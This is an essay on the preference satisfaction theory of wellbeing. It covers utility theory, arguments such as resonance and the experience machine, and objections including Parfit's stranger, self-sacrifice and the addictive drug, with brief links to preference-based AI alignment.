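# Is Wellbeing the Satisfaction of Preferences? The Theory, the Objections and the Consequences for Systems That Model Preferences

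## What does it mean to say that wellbeing is the satisfaction of preferences?

The preference satisfaction theory of wellbeing is the view that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they prefer, and badly to the extent that they do not. Philosophers also call it the desire theory, desire satisfactionism or preferentism. Its main rivals are hedonism, the view that a good life is a pleasant one, and objective list theories, on which things such as friendship or knowledge are good for people whether or not they want them. The theory became prominent in the twentieth century, especially in economics, where economists usually judge a policy by whether it moves people up their own preference rankings. Much work on AI systems that infer what people want rests on a similar view of people.

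### Wellbeing, desire and satisfaction

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines wellbeing as what is "non-instrumentally or ultimately good for a person". Money is good for people because of what it buys, so it is not itself part of anyone's wellbeing, though pleasure or friendship might be. Wellbeing is also specific to a person. A donation to charity may be morally good, and good for those who receive the money, without being good for the donor. Economists and many philosophers call wellbeing "welfare". "Happiness" is a less reliable synonym because it usually refers to a feeling.

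A desire is for a single thing, whereas a preference ranks one thing above another. A person can want both coffee and tea, and a preference puts one of them first. Philosophers tend to state the theory in terms of desires, and economists state it in terms of preferences. The philosopher Chris Heathwood (2016), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, gives the simplest form: getting what one wants is good in itself for a person, not getting it is bad in itself, and most or all of the theory's defenders would add that stronger desires count for more. The desire and preference versions mostly agree, but they can differ over whole lives. One way to score a life is to add up its satisfied desires and subtract the frustrated ones. Another is to ask which life, taken as a whole, the person would most like to lead. Heathwood points out that these methods can give different results, since a person may prefer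 a life that contains less satisfaction in total.

In this theory, a preference is satisfied when what the person prefers actually happens, even if she never knows of it or feels anything. The word "satisfaction" can mislead newcomers because it also names a feeling. If a mother wants her estranged son to recover from an illness, and he recovers in another country without her ever hearing of it, her preference is still satisfied. Someone who hallucinates that she has written a great novel may feel deeply satisfied, but her desire to write one remains unsatisfied.

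### What a preference is

In ordinary speech, "preference" can mean at least three things: liking, evaluation and choice. A diner who has to drive home may like wine more than water but, everything considered, rank water above wine for tonight. If she then mistakes one glass for the other, she may choose the wine. Because the three can differ, it matters which of them a theory of wellbeing is about.

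The philosopher of economics Daniel Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, argues that economists work with evaluations, even if they sometimes say otherwise. An evaluation is a ranking that influences choice. It is comparative because it ranks alternatives against each other, and subjective because it ranks them as the person understands them, mistakes included. It is total because it takes into account everything that bears on the choice, apart from the person's beliefs and the constraints on what is possible. A ranking of options by how much the person would enjoy them is therefore only partial, unless enjoyment is all they care about. Hausman allows that parts of a total ranking may rest on whim.

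Economists use "preference" differently from most people, who contrast it with duty. Most people would say that Bonnie preferred to go out with her friends but stayed at home because she had promised to babysit. An economist would say that, given the promise, she preferred to stay at home. Hausman (2011), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, gives a good reason for a theory of wellbeing to follow the economists. If wellbeing were the satisfaction of preferences in the everyday sense, anyone who kept a promise against their inclination would be worse off by definition. Doing the right thing may sometimes be bad for a person, but it should not be bad by definition. So the preferences in question are overall evaluations that take everything into account, including moral commitments.

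Some economists would rather define preferences without referring to mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), the economist Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preferences by choices, an approach now known as revealed preference theory. But choices also depend on beliefs. In an example Hausman borrows from the philosopher Francesco Guala, Tony and Vincent have opposite preferences but both go to Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio, while Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but falsely believes it is closed. People also have preferences about things they never get to choose, such as who wins an election.

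The choice-based reading still has defenders. Christopher Clarke, in *Preferences and Positivist Methodology in Economics*, argues that it is respectable to treat talk of preferences as shorthand for choices. Johanna Thoma, another philosopher of economics, would build beliefs into the description of the options, so that Tony counts as choosing from a menu without Pizza Vesuvio. Hausman replies that this gives up the attraction of the approach, which was that an observer could tell what someone chose from their behaviour. Whoever is right about economics, choice alone is a poor foundation for a theory of wellbeing, because it implies that Tony got the dinner he preferred. Heathwood draws a related distinction within desire. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), he holds that genuine attraction to a thing contributes to wellbeing but a mere disposition to act does not.

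In *What Preferences Really Are* (2018), the philosopher and economist Erik Angner rejects Hausman's account. He argues that preferences in economics are not judgements that one thing is better than another all told, and that economists do not need an explicit definition of preference at all. Part of his objection is that Hausman commits them to the view that people laboriously combine many partial rankings into a total one, which Angner thinks cognitive science has fairly conclusively refuted. Hausman replies that "total" describes what the ranking covers and implies nothing about how anyone arrived at it; he agrees that nobody could work out a complete ranking of everything. Angner may well be right that economists can do without a definition, but preference satisfaction theorists need one, because they hold that a good life consists in the satisfaction of certain attitudes and so must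 say which attitudes those are.

### Utility functions, and what they leave open

Economists usually express preferences in numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a person who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam. A utility function assigns higher numbers to preferred options. If only the ranking matters, Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff could be assigned 1, 2 and 3, or equally 1, 2 and 900.

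To capture how far apart the options are, the person considers a lottery that gives Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise, and compares it with Bangkok for certain. Suppose that the two seem equally good when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4. Set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and of Cardiff at 1. The expected utility of the lottery is the utility of each prize multiplied by its probability, added up:

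¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1 = ¾

Bangkok also gets ¾, because this person considers it equally good. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. If Amsterdam is set at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok gets 4, and the numbers carry the same information.

All this assumes that people rank lotteries by expected utility. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern identified the preferences for which the assumption holds. They must meet four conditions, or axioms:

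- **Completeness.** Of any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them. (Whether real people's preferences are like this is a separate matter.)
- **Transitivity.** If the person ranks Bangkok at least as high as Amsterdam, and Cardiff at least as high as Bangkok, then they rank Cardiff at least as high as Amsterdam.
- **Continuity.** Given a worst, a middling and a best option, some lottery between the worst and the best is exactly as good, in the person's eyes, as the middling one for certain. Hence no outcome is so terrible that the person would refuse every gamble containing it, however small its probability. This sounds extreme, but people do cross a road to pick up a $10 note.
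- **Independence.** If two lotteries are alike except for one prize, the person's ranking of the lotteries follows their ranking of that prize. Whatever the lotteries have in common makes no difference.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy these axioms if and only if the person ranks lotteries by their expected utility under some utility function. This function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

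The theorem implies nothing about what is good for anyone. The word "utility" suggests benefit, and some early utilitarians used it for a kind of sensation, but in the theorem it only represents preferences. In the chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, Hausman insists that utility is not something people seek. If Jill takes a banana because she prefers it to an apple, the banana's higher utility only records that preference. The axioms also don't limit what people can want. Someone who longed for pain could satisfy the axioms, and so could a parent who chooses shoes solely by what suits a seven-year-old.

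We cannot use these utilities to compare how well off two people are. Two travellers could have the same utility for every option in the holiday example, even if the options ranged from terrible to wonderful for one and only from bad to quite bad for the other. Nor can we infer that someone does what is best for her from the fact that she maximises her utility without a further premise about wellbeing, which no representation theorem can supply.

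### Three families of theory, and three versions of this one

The three families often agree about which things are good for people but disagree about why. Suppose a woman has a close friendship, enjoys it, and would not be without it. A hedonist will say it is good for her because of the pleasure it brings and the pain it spares her. A preference satisfaction theorist will say it is good for her because she wants it. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2025) describes objective list theorists as holding that goods such as health, education and friendship make people well off whether or not those people have particular mental states or satisfy their preferences. If someone has no interest in friends and gets no pleasure from them, only the objective list theorist has to say that friendship would still benefit that person.

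One can therefore treat people's preferences as a guide to what is good for them without accepting the theory. On the evidential account, preferences indicate what is good for people but do not make it good.

Preference satisfaction theorists disagree about which preferences count. Heathwood imagines someone who wants a slice of cherry pie, not knowing that they have recently developed a severe allergy to cherries. If *actual* preferences count, eating the slice is good in itself for that person, whatever harm it causes afterwards. If only *informed* preferences count, meaning those formed with accurate information and careful judgement, eating it probably is not good in itself, because the person would not have wanted the pie had they known about the allergy. An *ideal* preference is one that a person would have with complete information and unlimited powers of thought. This standard is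 far more demanding, because it requires a full grasp of how every alternative would turn out and what it would be like to live through.

Philosophers do not always keep the last two apart. The theory Heathwood calls the informed desire theory counts the desires a person would have if they knew and vividly appreciated all the non-evaluative facts, which makes it an ideal version in the sense just given. The facts must be non-evaluative because a theory of what is good for people cannot presuppose facts about what is good for them. Another variant, from the philosopher Peter Railton, is based on what the idealised person would want for their actual, less well-informed self.

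### How the theory took hold

Heathwood finds the idea as early as Plato's *Gorgias*, where Callicles asserts it and Plato raises it only to reject it. Writers often name Thomas Hobbes as an early adopter, because he wrote in 1651 that people call good whatever they desire. Henry Sidgwick gave what may be the first thorough discussion in *The Methods of Ethics*. He thought the theory more promising if it counted what a person would desire with perfect foresight of how things would turn out and feel, but he still did not endorse it. The economist A. C. Pigou, writing in 1920, still held that welfare consists of states of consciousness. He wanted to measure those states but could do so only indirectly, through money and people's desires, so he used desires as a sign of them. In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey, working on the theory of probability, stipulated that "goods" would mean the things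 a person ultimately desires. In 1977 the economist John Harsanyi wrote that in deciding what is good for an individual "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". Between Pigou and Harsanyi, economists had gone from treating satisfied preferences as a sign of wellbeing to treating them as what wellbeing consists in. Part of the reason was practical, since pleasure is hard to measure and to compare between people, but that difficulty is no evidence that the theory is true.

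### Four claims that come apart

People who speak of satisfying preferences often have several claims in mind at once:

- People act on stable preferences over outcomes.
- Rationality requires them to maximise the satisfaction of those preferences.
- A person's wellbeing consists in the satisfaction of their preferences.
- A system that serves people should satisfy their preferences.

Writers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions and values, have begun to distinguish such claims. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) identify one thesis about how people behave, one about what rationality is, and two about what an aligned system should do, for one person and for many. They describe these as a cluster of views rather than a unified theory. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) condenses the approach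 into three assumptions: that preferences adequately represent human values, that rationality consists of maximising their satisfaction, and that fitting AI models to preference data is a sound way to make them safe. Neither list includes the claim that wellbeing is the satisfaction of preferences, though that claim is the most obvious reason to want a system to satisfy anyone's preferences.

Each of the four claims can be false while another is true. An impulsive man may often act against his own settled rankings. His behaviour counts against the claim that people act on stable preferences, but his wellbeing could still consist in getting what he ranks highest, even if he is bad at getting it. A hedonist can accept that rational people maximise expected utility and still think that only their pleasure and pain make their own lives better or worse, because their utilities reflect everything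 they care about, including other people and causes.

A puzzle that the French economist Maurice Allais introduced in the early 1950s separates rationality from wellbeing in the other direction. In one version, one ticket is drawn from a hundred. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a draw in which 33 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. But they also prefer 33 tickets that pay $2,500 to 34 that pay $2,400, when all the other tickets pay nothing. The two choices differ only in what the remaining 66 tickets pay, and within each choice those tickets pay the same under both options. The pair of preferences therefore violates Independence, and no utility function can represent it as maximising expected utility. If these people are rational, as many think, then rationality does not require maximising expected utility. Getting what they prefer could still be what makes their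 lives go well.

The claim about serving people is just as independent of the preference satisfaction theory. An official might satisfy citizens' preferences out of respect for their right to run their own lives, while believing that much of what they want does them no good. And if the theory is true, hurting the driver in front might be good in itself for an enraged driver who wants that above all else, but a system that serves people should still refuse to help him.

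## What are the best arguments for the preference satisfaction theory?

Heathwood warns against expecting many direct arguments for a theory of wellbeing, because its principles may be among the most basic truths about value, with nothing deeper to derive them from. Philosophers and economists have still offered several arguments for the preference satisfaction theory, some much stronger than others.

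### Resonance

Suppose someone tells a man that his life would go better with opera in it. He has sat through plenty of opera, understands it well, and will never care for it. It is hard to believe that more opera would do him any good. In 1986 Peter Railton turned this thought into a principle: what is good in itself for a person must connect with what that person "would find in some degree compelling or attractive", at least if rational and aware. Philosophers now call the requirement resonance. It yields an argument for the theory:

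1. Nothing is good in itself for a person unless it can attract or engage that person, at least if they are rational and aware.
2. Wanting a thing is the clearest way of finding it attractive.
3. So what is good for a person consists in getting what they want, or would want.

Most people who accept Railton's principle do so because it seems right. Bruckner, in *Quirky Desires and Well-Being*, calls resonance one of the chief motivations for the desire theory and accepts it "leaving it largely undefended". That is reasonable, since the intuition about the opera is strong, but the conclusion goes beyond what the premises support. A meal can't nourish someone who can't digest it, but being digestible is not what makes food nourishing. Similarly, friendship might have to appeal to a person before it can benefit her, and still benefit her because of what friendship is.

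In *The Subjective/Objective Distinction in Well-being*, Wall and Sobel (2025) classify a theory as subjective if it lets "warrantless" attitudes ground wellbeing. These are attitudes that the independent value of their objects does not warrant. A taste for vanilla over chocolate is a plausible example. Resonance requires a link between wellbeing and people's attitudes, but it does not imply that attitudes can create value in this way.

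*A Hedonic Subjectivism* (2025) defends a theory on which a thing is good for a person if the person takes pleasure in it. Like the preference satisfaction theory, it ties people's good to their attitudes, but it doesn't rely on desire to do so.

Objective list theorists have tried to meet the demand too. Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, proposes that a thing belongs on the list if it passes five tests: most people want it most of the time; most of those who get it welcome it, even if they had not wanted it before; the satisfaction lasts; people who have overlooked its benefit can come to appreciate it; and they miss it badly when it is gone. A shy man who doesn't want friends, for example, may be persuaded to try making some and find his life better for it. So a person may not care about a good now, but experience will probably change their mind. Reichlin admits that some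 reasonable people may never come to value the thing, but holds that this does not make it any less good. Yet Railton's principle seemed most compelling for people like a contented hermit who has tried friendship and never cared for it.

How well resonance supports the preference satisfaction theory depends on how strictly we read the principle. If people must actually want each thing that benefits them, resonance is so close to the theory that it can hardly count as independent support. If they only have to be capable of caring about it, most of the goods on Reichlin's list will meet the requirement for most people. *Why Be a Subjectivist about Wellbeing?* (2022) makes a similar challenge, arguing that any statement of the principle must meet three criteria to support subjectivism (distinctness, exclusiveness and explicitness) and that none does.

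Alwood (2023), in *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being*, argues that every theory must allow for people who are alienated from their own good, and that sophisticated objectivists can accept a resonance constraint. Preference satisfaction theorists should probably concede the point about alienation. A student may come to want a quiet provincial life at forty, and the theory will then count that life as good for her even though the idea of it repels her now. Resonance is a problem for any theory on which knowledge benefits people who could never care about it, but it does not establish that knowledge is good because people care about it.

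An argument from reasons for action, which Heathwood also describes, has the same gap. Its premises are that people have reason to do only what satisfies their desires, and that they always have some reason to do what is in their own interest. It follows that whatever is in their interest satisfies some desire of theirs, but not that their interest consists in that satisfaction. The first premise is also at least as controversial as the theory it is supposed to support.

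### The experience machine

In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people, for the rest of their lives, whatever experiences they thought most valuable or enjoyable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version includes the experiences of writing a great novel, bringing about world peace and attending an early Rolling Stones gig. Nobody on the machine knows they are on it, and it never breaks down. Nozick thought that plugging in would be a big mistake, because people want to do certain things and to be a certain way.

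If hedonism is true, a life on the experience machine is better for almost anyone than their current life, because it contains more pleasure and less pain. Many people are confident that it would not be better, and conclude that hedonism is false. The preference satisfaction theory avoids this problem. A woman on the machine who wanted to write a novel has not written one, so her preference is not satisfied.

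One hedonist reply is to make the machine less bleak by letting its users make real choices and meet each other in a shared virtual world, but this will not satisfy many critics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hedonists do better to explain the intuition away. People who consciously chase pleasure tend to get less of it, because they cannot lose themselves in a book or a game. They will probably enjoy such activities more if they believe the activities matter apart from the pleasure. So even if hedonism were true, we could expect people to recoil from the machine, which makes their reaction weaker evidence against hedonism than it seems. Bramble, in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, bases hedonism on the claim that nothing can benefit or harm a being unless it affects how her experiences feel. Anyone who finds that claim obvious will also doubt the preference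 satisfaction theory, which counts as benefits some events that the person never hears about.

A person's refusal to plug into the experience machine also may not show what they think is best for them. A father might refuse because his children need him, while believing that he would be better off on the machine. The thought experiment only works if people set such concerns aside and ask what would be best for themselves, and it is hard to be sure that they do.

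Even if the objection defeats hedonism, it doesn't support the preference satisfaction theory over objective list theories, because an objective list theorist can point out that the machine provides no real friends or achievements. The preference satisfaction theory may even give a less comfortable answer, since it implies that plugging in is best for someone who knows all about the machine and wants nothing more than to spend a lifetime on it. Some readers will accept that, but others will think that Nozick's point applies to this person too.

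Heathwood gives an argument against hedonism that is simpler than the experience machine. A woman who is familiar with pleasure but wants certain other things more is plausibly better off getting those things. A committed hedonist will reply that she is mistaken about her own good.

### Unification

The most ambitious argument starts from a claim few people dispute: getting what you want is at least one of the things that are good for you. A preference satisfaction theorist then hypothesizes that it is the only thing good in itself, and tests this against the goods that rival theories propose.

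On one view, a pleasant experience is simply one that the person wants to be having, so the theory already covers pleasure. On another view, pleasure is a distinctive feeling to which somebody could be indifferent, and Heathwood doubts that such a feeling would do an indifferent person any good. Practically everyone wants friendship and knowledge, which would explain why they look like goods for everyone. Heathwood finds it at least as plausible that they do no good for the rare person with no interest in them at all as that they do.

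The argument is that nearly everyone wants the things that are plausibly good for people, and that this would explain more simply than a list of goods why those things are good. On this argument, we should accept the explanation because no counterexample defeats it.

But people may want friendship because they can tell that it is good, which would also explain the same pattern. Reichlin argues that a nearly universal desire is evidence that a thing is good, because it shows how widely people believe that the thing improves lives, but that the desire does not make it good.

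To decide between the two explanations, we need cases where the good and the desire don't occur together, and Reichlin gives some. Healthy people rarely think about their health, and people in free countries rarely rejoice that they can travel or speak their minds. They learn what these things were worth when they lose them. Goods that people rarely think about are less of a threat to the preference satisfaction theory than they appear.

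People can have preferences they aren't thinking about. A woman who never thinks about her kidneys still strongly prefers working kidneys to failing ones. Other preferences develop over time. A shy man who comes to love having friends wants them by the time they benefit him, or soon afterwards.

Reichlin's account is unclear about what makes friendship good. All five tests concern what people want, enjoy, come to appreciate or miss. If these attitudes only reveal that friendship is good, something else must make it good, and Reichlin points to basic features of human nature, such as our being social animals. But Reichlin also says that all the goods are good because they pass the tests. Friendship would then be good for the hermit partly because most other people like it, which is a strange reason.

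Other objective list theorists don't look for a common explanation. Reichlin quotes the philosopher Guy Fletcher's remark that "all explanation stops somewhere", and preference satisfaction theorists also have no deeper explanation of why satisfying a preference is good. But they leave only one good unexplained, while Reichlin's list has six: close relationships, knowledge, achievement, aesthetic experience, autonomy and health. This is a modest advantage, because hedonists share it and simplicity matters little if a theory gives the wrong answers. Heathwood accepts that the argument succeeds only if the theory can answer the many objections to it.

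### Preference autonomy

Harsanyi's name for his criterion of a person's good, "the principle of preference autonomy", suggests a moral argument. If a woman's good were something other than what she prefers, other people might know it better than she does, and would then be entitled to impose it on her. But nobody is entitled to run another adult's life, so her good must be what she prefers.

This argument assumes that knowing what is good for people entitles us to impose it on them, and that is false. A doctor may be sure that a competent patient is making his own life worse by refusing an operation, and still have no right to operate. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a theory of wellbeing has no direct moral implications. Someone could hold a highly elitist view of the good life and still oppose all interference in people's choices, as John Stuart Mill nearly did on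 some interpretations. An objective list theorist can also put autonomy on the list, so that overruling people harms them in one way even when it brings them other goods.

The preference satisfaction theory doesn't rule out interference either. Suppose a smoker wants a cigarette but wants far more to see her grandchildren grow up. Anyone who aims only to satisfy her preferences as fully as possible has a reason to hide her cigarettes. To object to this, we need a principle about respecting her decisions, and we can hold that principle whatever we think wellbeing is. So respect for persons doesn't support Harsanyi's view of what is good for people, though that view may still be right.

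### Measurement

Economists had a more practical motive. Pleasure is hard to measure, but anyone can observe choices. Economists could use choices to work out how people ranked their options and to put values on satisfied preferences, for example in money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the current dominance of desire theories to economists' move from pleasure to preferences. The argument would be that a science of welfare must study something measurable, and economists can measure preferences but not feelings, so welfare is the satisfaction of preferences.

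The conclusion follows only if welfare must be something economists can measure, and there is no reason to believe that. Schools can measure exam marks more easily than understanding, but that does not make the two the same.

Preferences are also harder to measure than the argument implies. We can infer them from choices only if we know what the chooser believes, as the two diners at Pizza Bella Napoli showed, and utilities built from choices don't solve the problem of comparing welfare between people. Informed and ideal preferences are even harder to observe, because many people never form them. Meanwhile, psychologists do try to measure happiness, through self-reports and daily questionnaires. Economists may have good practical reasons to measure welfare by preferences, but they can do that, as Pigou did, without holding that welfare consists in satisfying them.

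### Hybrid theories

The arguments from respect for persons and measurability do not support the theory. The arguments from resonance and unification give it some support, and the experience machine helps by weakening one rival. Together, these three make it plausible that what people want has something to do with what is good for them. They do not show that nothing else matters, so they leave room for hybrid theories, which hold that wellbeing depends on both preferences and other things.

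On a hybrid theory, some things are good for people independently of anyone's desires, but they benefit a particular person only if that person wants or enjoys them. Friendship benefits someone who cares about it and does nothing for the hermit, so the theory respects resonance. The woman on the experience machine misses out because she has achieved nothing, even though she wanted to. A hybrid theorist also expects people to want most of the things that benefit them, since nothing benefits them unless they want or enjoy it. The evidence behind the best arguments for the preference satisfaction theory therefore fits a hybrid theory about equally well.

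The two theories disagree about preferences for things that have no value of their own. Matters of taste favour the preference satisfaction theory here. If a woman wants her front door blue rather than green, a blue door seems better for her, though blue doors are no better than green ones. A hybrid theorist can answer that she benefits from enjoying the colour, and would gain nothing from a blue door she never saw. If so, the example doesn't show that a preference can create value by itself.

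## Which satisfied preferences seem to do a person no good?

If someone wants their front door to be blue but never sees it, satisfying that preference seems to do nobody any good. Philosophers have found more serious examples, and defenders of the preference satisfaction theory have revised it to deal with them. The revisions need as much scrutiny as the examples, because a revision that handles one case often gives the wrong answer in another.

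### Preferences about distant things

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has what people believe is a fatal disease. Parfit feels sympathy and strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger later recovers without Parfit hearing of it. If every satisfied preference is good for the person who has it, the recovery makes Parfit's life go better, which is hard to believe. Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, says this problem still has no generally accepted solution.

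Parfit's own solution was to count only desires about one's own life, though he admitted that it may be unclear what this excludes. The philosopher Mark Overvold had proposed a more exact rule in 1980. A desire counts only if what is desired could not be the case at a given time unless the person existed at that time. The stranger can be healthy whether or not Parfit exists, so Parfit's desire does not count. A desire to climb Mont Blanc does count, because nobody can climb it without existing. The rule also implies that nothing that happens after people die can benefit or harm them, which Overvold thought was right. Parfit disagreed, and held that the fulfilment of some desires about one's own life depends on what happens after one's death.

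Sports fans are a problem for both restrictions. A woman who has followed her team for thirty years may want it to win the final as much as she wants anything for herself. A win seems good for her, even though it is not about her life and could have happened without her. Heathwood makes a similar point about devoted parents, who plausibly benefit when their children do well. I think a theory that discards these preferences loses much of its appeal, because they are among the ones people care about most.

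Heathwood suggests that what matters is whether the person knows the preference is satisfied. The fan knows that her team has won, but Parfit never learns of the recovery. If he had read about it in a newspaper, it would be more plausible that the recovery did him some good. But the awareness requirement also has a difficult case. Suppose a man's wife has an affair, which he would hate, but he never finds out and it never affects anything else he cares about. Many people think he is still worse off.

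A defender can partly accommodate this. If the man's wife were faithful, he would have what he wants and know it, which would be good for him. The affair deprives him of this good, so he is worse off than he might have been, even though nothing bad for him in itself has happened. This answer works only if the theory requires both that the preferred thing happens and that the person is aware of it. If believing it were enough, the deceived husband would be as well off as a happily married one, and the woman on the experience machine as well off as a real novelist. The theory would then lose its main advantage over hedonism.

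People who think that the affair harms the husband directly will find this too weak. They could follow the philosopher Mark Lukas, who accepts that Parfit's life goes better when the stranger recovers. This view is consistent, but it also applies to a prisoner who gets no news and longs for peace in a dozen distant countries. If peace comes to all of them, the view implies that his life is going very well in a dozen respects, though nothing in his cell has changed.

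Barrett, in *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, distinguishes what people want for their own sake from what they want for someone else's. A father can want his daughter to win an award for her sake or for his own. If only desires people have for their own sake affect their wellbeing, Parfit gains nothing from the stranger's recovery, because he wanted it for the stranger's sake. But a father who wants the award purely for his daughter's sake still seems to gain something when she wins. The account may also be circular if wanting something for one's own sake means wanting it because it would be good for oneself.

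The case of the stranger is decisive against the unrestricted theory, unless one accepts Lukas's view. In *The Problem of Defective Desires*, Heathwood (2005) defends a simple version of the theory against many other objections but concludes that it is probably false because of this one. The awareness requirement is the best repair, but it has the drawback that an undiscovered betrayal can only be a missed benefit, not a harm.

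### Pointless and cruel preferences

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls describes a gifted man whose aim is to count blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. An awareness requirement doesn't rule out this case, since he knows he is getting what he wants. The philosopher Fred Feldman gives a nastier example of a terrorist who wants above all to see children suffer, and who succeeds. On the preference satisfaction theory, both men could have excellent lives, and more information need not change what either of them wants.

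Heathwood accepts this and argues that it is less strange than it sounds. We can rank lives by their virtue, dignity and achievement as well as by wellbeing, so we can think that the grass-counter achieves very little and the terrorist is wicked without denying that they are well off. Part of what outrages us about the terrorist's life is the injustice of such a terrible person doing well.

I find this convincing about the terrorist but less so about the grass-counter. Suppose two parents could choose between two lives for their newborn son, with equal satisfaction in each. In the first he counts grass, and in the second he has friends, interesting work and children of his own. Nearly all parents would choose the second and say they were choosing it for his sake. Heathwood can reply that parents want more for their children than wellbeing. But if they want something purely for their son's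 sake, it is hard to see why it isn't part of what is good for him.

Bruckner also thinks that satisfying "quirky" desires like this one adds to wellbeing, provided the person can explain to others what makes the object attractive. Such an explanation makes the grass-counter easier to understand, but a grass-counter who couldn't give one would seem to benefit just as much from counting.

Heathwood also accepts that the terrorist has some reason to do what he does, because it benefits him. But Heathwood suggests that a benefit to one person does not by itself give other people a reason to provide it, so others need not have a reason to help the terrorist. Their reasons depend on what would be good overall, which may depend on whether the person deserves the benefit. A defender of the theory can accept this, but it gives wellbeing a smaller place in morality than many people think it has. Neither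 case refutes any version of the theory, though the grass-counter case is a good reason to consider a hybrid theory.

### Self-sacrifice

Overvold designed his restriction to answer another objection. He imagined a father who wants more than anything else that his four sons should attend an expensive private college. The father has little money but a very large life insurance policy. After thinking it over carefully, he arranges his own death so that the family can collect. His sons finish college and lead happy lives. The father has clearly sacrificed himself, but Overvold argued that the theory makes this impossible:

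1. An act is self-sacrifice only if it is voluntary, informed and worse for the person than some alternative.
2. If an act is voluntary, it is what the person most prefers to do.
3. If it is also informed, then according to the theory it is best for that person.
4. So no voluntary and informed act can be worse for the person than an alternative, and nobody can ever sacrifice themselves.

The objection is especially serious for a theory based on overall evaluations. Hausman chose overall evaluations so that people who reluctantly keep their promises would not be worse off by definition. But if the best outcome for a person is the one they rank highest overall, someone who knowingly gives up everything for others is better off by definition, which is at least as bad.

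Heathwood (2011), in *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice*, answers that the third step fails if we score lives by adding up the satisfactions and frustrations within them, as a *summative* theory does:

wellbeing = total strength of satisfied desires − total strength of frustrated desires

Preference theories of wellbeing usually count only things that people want for their own sake. If a woman wants snow in the mountains only because she has booked a skiing trip, and then has to cancel the trip, the snow does her no good. Subtracting frustrated preferences from the total is also open to question. Heathwood has asked whether frustration is the bad counterpart of satisfaction, and one could hold instead that people are harmed when they get things they are averse to.

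To illustrate the reply with invented figures, suppose the father's early death gives him +100 for his sons' education and −20 for the desires that dying frustrates, a total of 80. If he lives, he gets −100 because his sons miss college, but +10 a year for thirty years from everything else in his life, a total of 200. He prefers the life worth 80, so he gives up 120 units of wellbeing for his sons. The theory therefore allows for self-sacrifice, even though he did what he most wanted to do.

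According to Heathwood, a fully informed man could prefer the life with less satisfaction in it because people can know what they will want later and not be moved by it now, as when they avoid the dentist. Someone could also choose the less satisfying life without weakness of will. Suppose an evil genius offers a kind woman either a life of luxury that she will enjoy while everyone else is miserable, or a life of toil that she will hate while everyone else flourishes. The genius will also make sure that she won't care about other people in either life. She knows that luxury would satisfy far more of her desires, but she chooses toil.

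Small sacrifices are harder for the summative theory. *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood 2019) describes two friends who both badly want the last slice of pizza. One pretends to be full so that the other can have it. She craves the slice all evening but never regrets her decision. Unlike the father, she loses no future satisfactions. If we measure the strength of her desires by what she would choose, we might give 7 to her desire that her friend have the slice and 6 to her desire to have it herself. Giving it away then scores 7 − 6 = 1, and eating it scores 6 − 7 = −1. The theory implies that she did what was best for herself, even though her act seems selfless.

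One reply is to deny that choices reveal how strong a desire is. In *Desire and motivation in desire theories of well-being*, Mariqueo-Russell (2023) argues that desires do not always motivate people in proportion to their strength. If so, the woman may have acted on the weaker of her two desires. He uses the same idea to answer the objection that desire theories imply severe depression does not make people worse off. A depressed man who no longer tries to see his friends might still want to see them very much.

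Overvold's argument refutes any version of the theory on which the best outcome for a person is whichever one they prefer overall when they choose. Of the versions of the theory, this kind is closest to the way economists use preferences. Requiring the person to be better informed does not answer the argument, because the father knew what he was doing. The argument does not refute the summative theory, provided that theory does not measure the strength of desires by choices alone.

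### The drug that gives no pleasure

Parfit had a different objection to the summative theory. He imagines offering to inject one of its supporters with an addictive drug. Every morning for the rest of their life, they would wake up with an extremely strong desire for another injection, which they could satisfy at once from ample supplies that Parfit provides. Neither the desire nor the injection would be pleasant or painful, though the desire would become very painful if it went unsatisfied for an hour. Their life would otherwise go on as before. Few people would accept this offer.

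Suppose that the morning desire has a strength of 8, and that the person also wishes, with a strength of 3, not to be addicted. Each day then brings

8 − 3 = +5

which comes to 1,825 in a year. One might object that people who refuse the drug get +3 a day, because they want not to be addicted and aren't. But this still leaves them 2 a day behind. And if Parfit made the craving come twice a day, the daily total for the addict would rise to 8 + 8 − 3 = 13. According to the summative theory, Parfit would be doing people a favour by making them want things that they had no interest in before.

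Parfit concluded that the theory should count only *global* preferences, which are about a person's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. Most people would prefer a life without the addiction, so the global version implies that they are better off without it. In Plant's *Can I Get A Little Less Satisfaction, Please?* (2020), a struggling painter is poor and miserable but firmly believes that life would go worse as an accountant. The global version implies that the painter is right, which is attractive because there is something disconcerting about insisting otherwise. However, Plant argues that the global version is equivalent to the theory that wellbeing consists in being satisfied with one's life overall, and he rejects both.

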